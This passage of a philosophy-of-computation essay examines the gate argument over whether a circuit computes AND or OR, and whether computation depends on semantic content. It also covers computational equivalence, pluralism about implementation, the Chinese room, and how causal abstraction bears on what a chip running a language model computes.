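Dewhurst agrees that the voltages don't determine whether Sprevak's circuit is an AND gate or an OR gate, but he denies that this leaves it undetermined which computation the circuit performs. We can still distinguish the circuit from its mirror image, which outputs 0 volts when both inputs are 0 volts, and 5 volts otherwise. If we put both circuits in one machine and send each an input of 0 volts and an input of 5 volts, the first outputs 0 volts and the second 5 volts. The two circuits are different processors, and Dewhurst holds that their voltage tables fully specify the computations they perform.

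On this view, a voltage is an instance of a digit, not a representation of it. Dewhurst borrows Piccinini's example of a program instruction to repeat some action until a variable P has the value TRUE. In the machine, TRUE is only the state that P must be in for the repetition to stop, and we can describe that state physically, even though the word suggests a claim about the world.

Dewhurst thus denies that whatever computes must compute some particular function, a premise Sprevak needs. His circuit computes, but it computes neither AND nor OR until somebody assigns values to its voltages. He knows that many people will find it odd to separate computation from logic, but doing so lets him avoid circular reasoning. If cognitive scientists hope to use computation to help explain how mental states get their content, they can't also use that content to say what the computation is.

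Circularity is the most serious threat to a theory that individuates computations by the same content it is meant to explain. A theorist who assumes that a voltage stands for 1, and then tries to explain how a thought can be about Paris, is not obviously arguing in a circle. But they still have to explain how the voltage comes to stand for 1.

### When two devices compute the same thing

If voltage tables individuate computations, it is unclear how an electrical device could perform the same computation as a hydraulic one, which has water pressures in place of voltages. Even with electrical devices, we have to decide how to group the voltages as well as what each group stands for. Shagrir modifies his pair of gates so that they respond to three ranges of voltage: below 2.5 volts, from 2.5 to 5 volts, and above 5 volts. Both gates are OR gates if only the lowest range stands for 0, but the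 pair is a half-adder again if the two lower ranges stand for 0.

Piccinini allows that the device implements several computations at once, and that its context determines which of them best explains what it does. Dewhurst says it performs one computation, with three types of digit. On his view, it can't be computationally equivalent to the original half-adder, which has only two types, even if an engineer uses both devices for the same sums. Dewhurst accepts this and says the two devices are equivalent only as algorithms.

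But no two circuits are physically exactly alike, so by the same reasoning perhaps no two devices ever perform the same computation. Dewhurst calls this a serious issue and is unsure how a mechanist should respond. One of his suggestions is to let experts decide which physical differences matter, so that they might count voltage but not temperature. Shagrir (*In defense of the semantic view of computation*) also warns that Dewhurst's approach might undermine the notion of computational equivalence.

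Fresco and Miłkowski think that a mechanist can keep the notion of computational equivalence. They hold that two systems are computationally equivalent if they process the same number of distinct digits, have the same number of processing units, and preserve the same input-output relations between the digits. Suppose the low range is 0.1 to 0.5 volts in one gate and 0.11 to 0.5 volts in another. The gates are equivalent because each has two digits and one processing unit, and the digits stand in the same relations. A hydraulic gate can meet the same conditions. Two early IBM computers, the 709 and the 7090, shared their logic diagrams, though the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors. Their tubes and transistors weren't interchangeable, but this doesn't prevent the computers from being equivalent.

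This is a good answer to the worry about small physical differences, but it leaves a problem about the mirror-image gates. Fresco and Miłkowski agree with Dewhurst that these gates are distinct, because they behave differently within one machine. But if the gates are in separate machines, we can pair the high voltage of one with the low voltage of the other, and the low with the high. Their tables then match, because each gate outputs one particular digit only when both its inputs are that digit.

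The wires exclude this pairing within a single machine, because a high voltage leaving one gate arrives as a high voltage at the next. But no wire connects an electrical gate in one machine to a hydraulic gate in another. Fresco and Miłkowski ask that the hydraulic gate's relations correspond to conjunction (logical AND). However, the electrical gate corresponds to conjunction only if its high voltage stands for "true".

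A mechanist could reply that the mirror-image gates are equivalent whenever they are in separate machines. Dewhurst comes close to this. He grants, crediting Sprevak with the point, that there is perhaps no computational difference between the gates in isolation, since each could serve as an AND gate. Matching patterns would then be enough to explain how electrical and hydraulic devices can be equivalent, which much weakens Sprevak's marbles example. Matching patterns would still not distinguish AND from OR. Fresco and Miłkowski accept that equivalent devices may be open to both uses, and that a gate's use depends partly on the system around it. They allow that this may involve a modest kind of meaning, internal to the machine. Sprevak requires very little content, so the two positions may be close.

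Sprevak responds that all three of Dewhurst's replies contradict the judgements of experts in computer science. Dewhurst, who reports this response from private correspondence, says that we may overrule experts if we have an independent reason to. The reason he gives is that content depends on an observer. This fits poorly with his other suggestion, that experts should decide which physical differences matter. Computer scientists ignore small differences in voltage partly because they regard two circuits as the same kind of logic gate. Dewhurst would have to accept their judgement about voltages while rejecting the judgement about logic gates that it partly rests on.

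### What decides between AND and OR

The gate argument counts more directly against Piccinini than against Egan, although Egan was Sprevak's main target. If 5 volts stands for 1, the state has mathematical content, which Egan already includes in the theory. To challenge her position, one has to argue that some other kind of content determines which mathematical content a state has. Shagrir used the gate to argue for this in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* in January 2026.

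In Shagrir's example, a gate connects two touch sensors to a robotic arm and outputs a low voltage only when both inputs are low. In the first scenario, a high voltage signals pressure on a sensor, and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. We explain the movement by saying that the gate computes OR. In the second scenario, a low voltage signals pressure, and the arm moves only if both sensors are touched, which we explain by saying that the gate computes AND. The gate is physically the same in both scenarios. According to Shagrir, it computes different functions because its voltages represent different things about the surface of the arm, and this specific content determines the logical function.

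He adds that Egan can't adopt Dewhurst's solution, because if a computational theory doesn't distinguish OR from AND, mathematical content is no longer part of the theory and becomes a gloss like any other.

Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the scenarios differ in their causes. The sensors send different voltages to the gate, and the gate responds to each according to its causal organisation. She argues that specifying how the gate behaves with each input fully determines its computational description, without appeal to content. A theorist may say that a high voltage represents pressure, but this is a gloss on the causal facts.

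Egan is right that we can explain the arm's movement without mentioning content. Her answer is less convincing about the gate, because its voltage table is the same in both scenarios and fits both functions. The scenarios differ in how the gate connects to the sensors and the arm. If these connections determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, then something outside the gate, even if purely causal, helps to individuate its computation.

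So there is at least one alternative to content, and others have developed it. Shagrir reports that Piccinini appeals to a component's causal relations with its immediate inputs and outputs. Shagrir objects that the ambiguity can be extended to the whole system, and some of Piccinini's allies therefore appeal to facts about the environment. Shagrir thinks that content accounts for these outside factors better than its rivals do. The gate argument shows that a device's voltage table leaves its logical function open, but it doesn't by itself show that content is the better account. Sprevak's conclusion follows only if nothing other than content can determine the function.

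Each of these proposals allows a system's surroundings to affect what it computes, a position called computational externalism. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the opposing view, that physically identical systems always have the same computational structure, given the same laws of nature. A semantic account leads to externalism if content depends on surroundings, as many philosophers believe it does. Two identical circuits in different machines could then compute different functions. Sprevak's three arguments are compatible with this, since the thin notion of content they use doesn't require a state to get its content from inside the system. Dewhurst holds that surroundings play no part in determining what a system computes. He allows that what a person thinks about may depend on the outside world, but takes this to show that thinking requires more than computation.

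## Objectivity, pluralism and artificial systems

If content helps to determine what a system computes, the computation can't be more objective than the content. Dewhurst thinks this is reason enough to reject the received view. Sprevak says the minimal content he requires doesn't have to involve a thinking agent, but Dewhurst argues that in computers it always does.

Dewhurst adapts an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A vending machine for American quarters also takes Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. An internal state, C, switches on whenever the machine detects either coin. Nothing inside the machine determines whether C represents a quarter or a quarter-balboa. To decide, we would have to look at which country the machine is in and which coin it usually receives. Dewhurst infers that C has its content only relative to an external observer.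 He thinks the same is true of a computer's voltages. Engineers can agree on what the voltages stand for, but a computation that depends on their agreement is objective only relative to their community.

The example supports a weaker conclusion. The machine's location and its usual coins are facts about its surroundings, not about how anyone interprets it, so the content of C might depend on them without depending on an observer. Dewhurst admits that he has only begun the argument and leaves the full case for later. Still, defenders of a semantic account need to explain how a state can be about something when nobody interprets it.

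### Content without an observer

One popular explanation appeals to natural selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, and they would have this function even if nobody had thought about hearts. Similarly, a state in an animal's brain might represent food because states of that kind led the animal's ancestors to eat. Coelho Mollo reviews this approach and its main difficulty in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*. Selection would have favoured the same circuit in a toad's brain whether its state meant "insect" or "food", so several readings remain open, as with the frog's fly-detecting state.

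On another approach, a state represents whatever shares its structure, as a map represents a city by sharing its layout. But shared structure is nearly as easy to find as Putnam's mappings, so a theory that relies on it alone gives almost every state many contents.

Sprevak doesn't treat the problem as solved. In the abstract of a 2013 paper listed on PhilPeople, he calls it the hard problem of naturalising representations. The paper explores avoiding it by treating talk of representations in the brain as a useful fiction, and raises two serious objections to this approach.

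Coelho Mollo proposes to use computation to explain representation, the reverse of what a semantic account does. He starts from a version of the mechanistic account on which a system computes only if computing is part of what it is for. This version has to rely on function rather than content to exclude the rock, which isn't for anything. Natural selection would help to determine what a brain computes, and a theory of content could build on that.

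The reversal removes the threat of circularity, since computation no longer depends on content. But function must then determine which computation a system performs, and the gate examples show how hard that is. If we can't tell from its function whether a circuit in the brain computes AND or OR, a theory of content that starts from the computation will have the same uncertainty.

### Pluralism about implementation

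In a 2018 handbook chapter, Sprevak returned to the triviality arguments, examining four from Searle, Putnam, Chalmers and Ian Hinckfuss. He finds that they vary in strength, scope and plausibility but do rule out the mapping account. More sophisticated theories can defeat them only by giving something up, and Sprevak uses the arguments to measure how much. He therefore thinks philosophers should welcome them. To keep the sacrifice small, he tentatively proposes pluralism about implementation, the view that more than one set of conditions can settle what counts as implementing a computation.

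Some of the drawbacks may be familiar from the earlier debates, such as Chalmers's reliance on a single formalism, Dewhurst's conclusion about logic gates and the semantic account's need for a theory of content. If no single set of conditions has to cover every case, a pluralist may not have to accept all of these drawbacks in each one.

But a pluralist who accepts too many sets of conditions will again have to count the rock as a computer. Sprevak already excludes the most permissive set, which requires only a mapping, when he rejects the mapping account. A pluralist also needs a reason to apply different sets in different cases. If the reason is only that people have different interests, pluralism starts to look like anti-realism.

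In *Computation in Context*, André Curtis-Trudel makes a related proposal that helps with this worry. He argues that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of labelling its physical states, which the context supplies. He borrows a comparison from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks how many there are, we can't answer until we know what to count. There are 52 cards but one pack, and counting fractions of cards would give many other numbers. This doesn't make counting trivial, because once we know what to count, the answer is a matter of fact.

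On this view, our interests determine which question we ask, but not its answer. That may be all an engineer needs. But cognitive science needs realism about computation, which requires something other than an inquirer's choice to determine how to label the brain's states.

### Calculators, compilers and brains

Sprevak defends the claim that brains literally compute in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, a commentary on the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's *The Brain Abstracted*. Chirimuuta argues that computational models simplify the brain and that we should treat them as analogies. Sprevak agrees that the models simplify but argues that this doesn't make them mere analogies, since we also simplify when we describe ordinary computers. The two had earlier discussed pluralism and the naturalising of representation on the podcast Brain Inspired (*Computation and the Mind*, 2021).

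A pocket calculator, for example, is clearly a computer. We say that it computes addition, although addition is defined for every pair of numbers and the calculator can handle only those that fit on its display. Programmers likewise say that a computer runs the code they wrote, although it actually runs the output of a compiler, which may have reordered the steps, replaced calculations with look-up tables and added new operations. We still treat the programmer's version as a literal description of what the computer does, at the right level of simplification.

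Sprevak adds that the description of the calculator as an adding machine applies only under certain conditions, usually ones that people control because they want to use the device. It doesn't describe an inherent property that the calculator has in every environment, and it may not apply on the surface of the Sun, in a vat of sea water or inside an active MRI scanner.

Chirimuuta replies that calculators literally compute because people built them to fit the mathematics closely enough to be useful, and asks why we should think that evolution works like a computer engineer. Engineers keep hardware and software separate, whereas in living things structure and function depend heavily on each other. Sprevak suggests that organisms face well-defined computational problems in surviving and reproducing, and that evolutionary pressures tune brains to solve them. His suggestion relies on those problems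 really being computational, because evolution also tunes stomachs to digest food, and we don't conclude from this that stomachs compute.

### Computing and having a mind

A machine such as a calculator can compute without having a mind. Chalmers uses the term "computational sufficiency" for the much stronger claim that implementing the right computation is enough for a mind. In 2012 Sprevak observed that this claim had once been an important principle of artificial intelligence but had fallen into the background, while cognitive scientists still relied on computation to explain particular abilities.

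Sufficiency still matters to anyone who asks whether an AI system could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a framework for classifying objections to that possibility, includes the triviality arguments. It also raises a problem that would remain even if Chalmers's reliability condition excluded the rock. Under that condition, whether a system computes depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, but whether it is conscious seems to depend only on what actually happens in it.

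The best-known argument against sufficiency is Searle's Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room while people pass in Chinese sentences on slips of paper. He manipulates the symbols by following a program by hand, and passes back sensible replies. He still would not come to understand Chinese "just by going through the steps" of the program, in words quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

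Searle's Chinese room argument is meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding. For it to succeed, Searle must be able to run whatever program somebody proposes. He takes the Church–Turing thesis to guarantee that he can. The thesis says, roughly, that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can work out by following rules with pencil and paper. In *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, Sprevak (2007) argues that the thesis doesn't guarantee this and that the room can't run every program. We could therefore accept what Searle says about the room and still hold that understanding consists in running a program.

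In *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* (2022), Sprevak argues that some computational methods are not effective, where an effective method is one that a human could, in principle, carry out. He counts two methods as different if, in the worst case, they need different amounts of time or memory as the problem grows, even if they always give the same answers. Some quantum methods differ in this way from every known effective method, and they include steps that an idealised human can't perform at will. His argument again relies on the difference between solving the same task and working in the same way.

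Filipovic (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, objects that Sprevak's reply to Searle is not independent of the standard replies. Sprevak agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese. According to Filipovic, Sprevak must either give up part of his reply or accept one of the standard ones.

The reply is also of little help to someone who thinks that today's language models understand what they write. These models run on ordinary chips, and their programs consist largely of multiplications and additions that a clerk could do on paper. To exempt them from Searle's Chinese room argument with this reply, one would have to argue that a chip doing many operations at once uses a different method from a clerk doing them one at a time.

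It isn't obvious that the chip is what would have the mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to this entity.

### A chip running a language model

A language model is a large neural network, a program that repeatedly multiplies and adds lists of numbers and applies simple functions to the results. Training adjusts some of these numbers until the network predicts text well. Engineers know what arithmetic the chip should do, but not what method the network has learned for, say, comparing two prices. So asking what the chip computes can mean asking about the arithmetic or about the learned method.

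Sprevak's 2010 and 2012 papers don't discuss such models. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon (2026) warn that carrying over assumptions about words, maps and diagrams to representations inside modern AI systems causes many difficulties, but their warning doesn't establish what a chip computes. The following verdicts are inferences from the accounts, not views Sprevak has stated.

| Account | Does the chip compute? | What determines which computation? |
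|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Yes, but so does the desk under it | Nothing, since it implements almost every computation |
| Mechanistic | Yes | How its circuits treat voltages, and perhaps what the chip is for |
| Semantic | Yes, if its states have content | What the states stand for |
| Pluralist | Yes, on any plausible set of conditions | It depends on which conditions apply |

The arithmetic is the easier level. Schweizer writes that hardware we have designed and built performs genuine computations in an "obvious and pragmatically indispensible sense". Which arithmetic it performs may still depend on the designers. Eight high voltages in a row can stand for 255 or, in the usual format for negative numbers, for −1, and the same adding circuit works for both. A mechanist can describe what the circuit does to the voltages without choosing between these readings. On a semantic account, the engineers'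 choice of format determines which arithmetic the circuit performs.

Coelho Mollo expects that the functions of any future artificial cognitive system will almost certainly depend on minds, either directly, through the purposes of designers and users, or indirectly, through the artificial processes that produce it. A claim that a model has a mind because of what it computes would then rely on the minds of its designers. The claim wouldn't be circular, because those minds aren't the model's own, but it would no longer explain the model's mind in purely non-mental terms.

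### The method that the network has learned

The best guide to the learned method is Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), written for a special issue that Sprevak and Fallon edited. The paper discusses a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

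To say when a network uses this algorithm, Geiger and colleagues refine Chalmers's idea that a system's causal structure must mirror the computation. They require that, for every relevant change i that we could make to a system L, there is a corresponding change ω(i) to the algorithm H such that:

- τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here τ translates states of the system into states of the algorithm. If we alter some activity in the network and let it run, the result must match what the algorithm would have given under a corresponding change, such as forcing its first comparison to come out as "no".

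In a network built by hand, the translation can be simple. One unit outputs x − y when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for y − x. Their outputs are equal only if x and y are equal, so together the two units test whether x equals y. But when researchers trained a network on the task, they couldn't match groups of its units with the steps of the algorithm. They succeeded only after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer, so that each step corresponded to a combination of many units. Much research on language models assumes that linear translations like this are enough to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, truthfulness and the like.

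This is awkward for a mechanist. The chip's digits are voltages, and a combination of many stored numbers isn't one of those digits. A mechanist could reply that the learned algorithm belongs to a higher-level mechanism, but would then have to explain what makes the combinations real parts of that mechanism.

It is also unclear how much translation to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares the first pair and then works out the final answer directly from all four objects, with no part that compares the second pair.

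| First pair | Second pair | Circuit's first comparison | Circuit's final answer | Do these two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | yes | yes | yes |
| match | differ | yes | no | no |
| differ | match | no | no | yes |
| differ | differ | no | yes | no |

The last column is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches, so we can use a suitable translation to find the missing comparison in the circuit. We can even find the corresponding changes. To force the first comparison to be "yes", we fix its value and rewrite the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair. But many people would deny that this circuit really uses the three-step algorithm.

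If we allow every translation, triviality returns. Geiger and colleagues report a theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025. Roughly, if a network solves a task, is large enough and never maps two different states to the same state in the next layer, it implements every algorithm for that task. Unlike Putnam's rock, the network must already give the right answers. But the theorem leaves us unable to say which method the network uses. The same question arose for the machine that always outputs zero and the prime-tester. The theorem shows that the translations exist, but they are very hard to find in practice.

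Content might narrow down the options, and Geiger and colleagues cite Sprevak's 2010 paper for this strategy. There is some evidence that networks acquire content in training. For example, researchers trained a network on games of Othello and found that its internal states encode the position on the board, a meaning no engineer assigned them. By Geiger and colleagues' criteria, a state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information in its task, and the state can misrepresent the thing.

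These criteria partly depend on the answer we are looking for. To say how a network uses a state, we need some account of its method. Misrepresentation raises the same problem. If a network wrongly treats two different objects as a match, we can say that it misrepresents them only if we credit it with the general algorithm. We could instead credit it with a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception, and then it would have made no mistake. So if we are to use content to choose between algorithms, that content can't come only from the role that an algorithm gives to a state.

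Training history might be a more independent source of content. Training favours states that help a network predict text, much as natural selection favours states that help an animal eat, so Sprevak's suggestion about evolution would extend naturally to networks. But training rewards correct predictions however the network makes them, and people choose what it rewards.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept a permissive notion of implementation and be stricter about explanation. They think a good explanation should usually help us predict what a system will do in new cases. For example, if a model has learned a general method for telling whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers, it should also succeed with prices in Turkish lira. They report that Huang and colleagues, using only linear translations, found that locating such methods inside models helps predict how the models perform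 on variants of a task. A contrived translation is unlikely to help. Curtis-Trudel similarly argues that if a robot in a maze implements every path-finding algorithm, learning that it implements a particular one doesn't tell us which way it will go.

A pluralist could let engineers individuate the chip's arithmetic by number formats while researchers individuate the learned method by linear translations and success on new inputs. This could trouble a realist, because usefulness depends on who is predicting and why, and Geiger and colleagues accept that good explanations are tailored to people's goals and interests. But they also suggest that an algorithm will predict new cases well only if the states that carry it are native to how the system works. For instance, whether later layers of a network can easily read the result of a comparison from earlier layers doesn't depend on anyone's interests.
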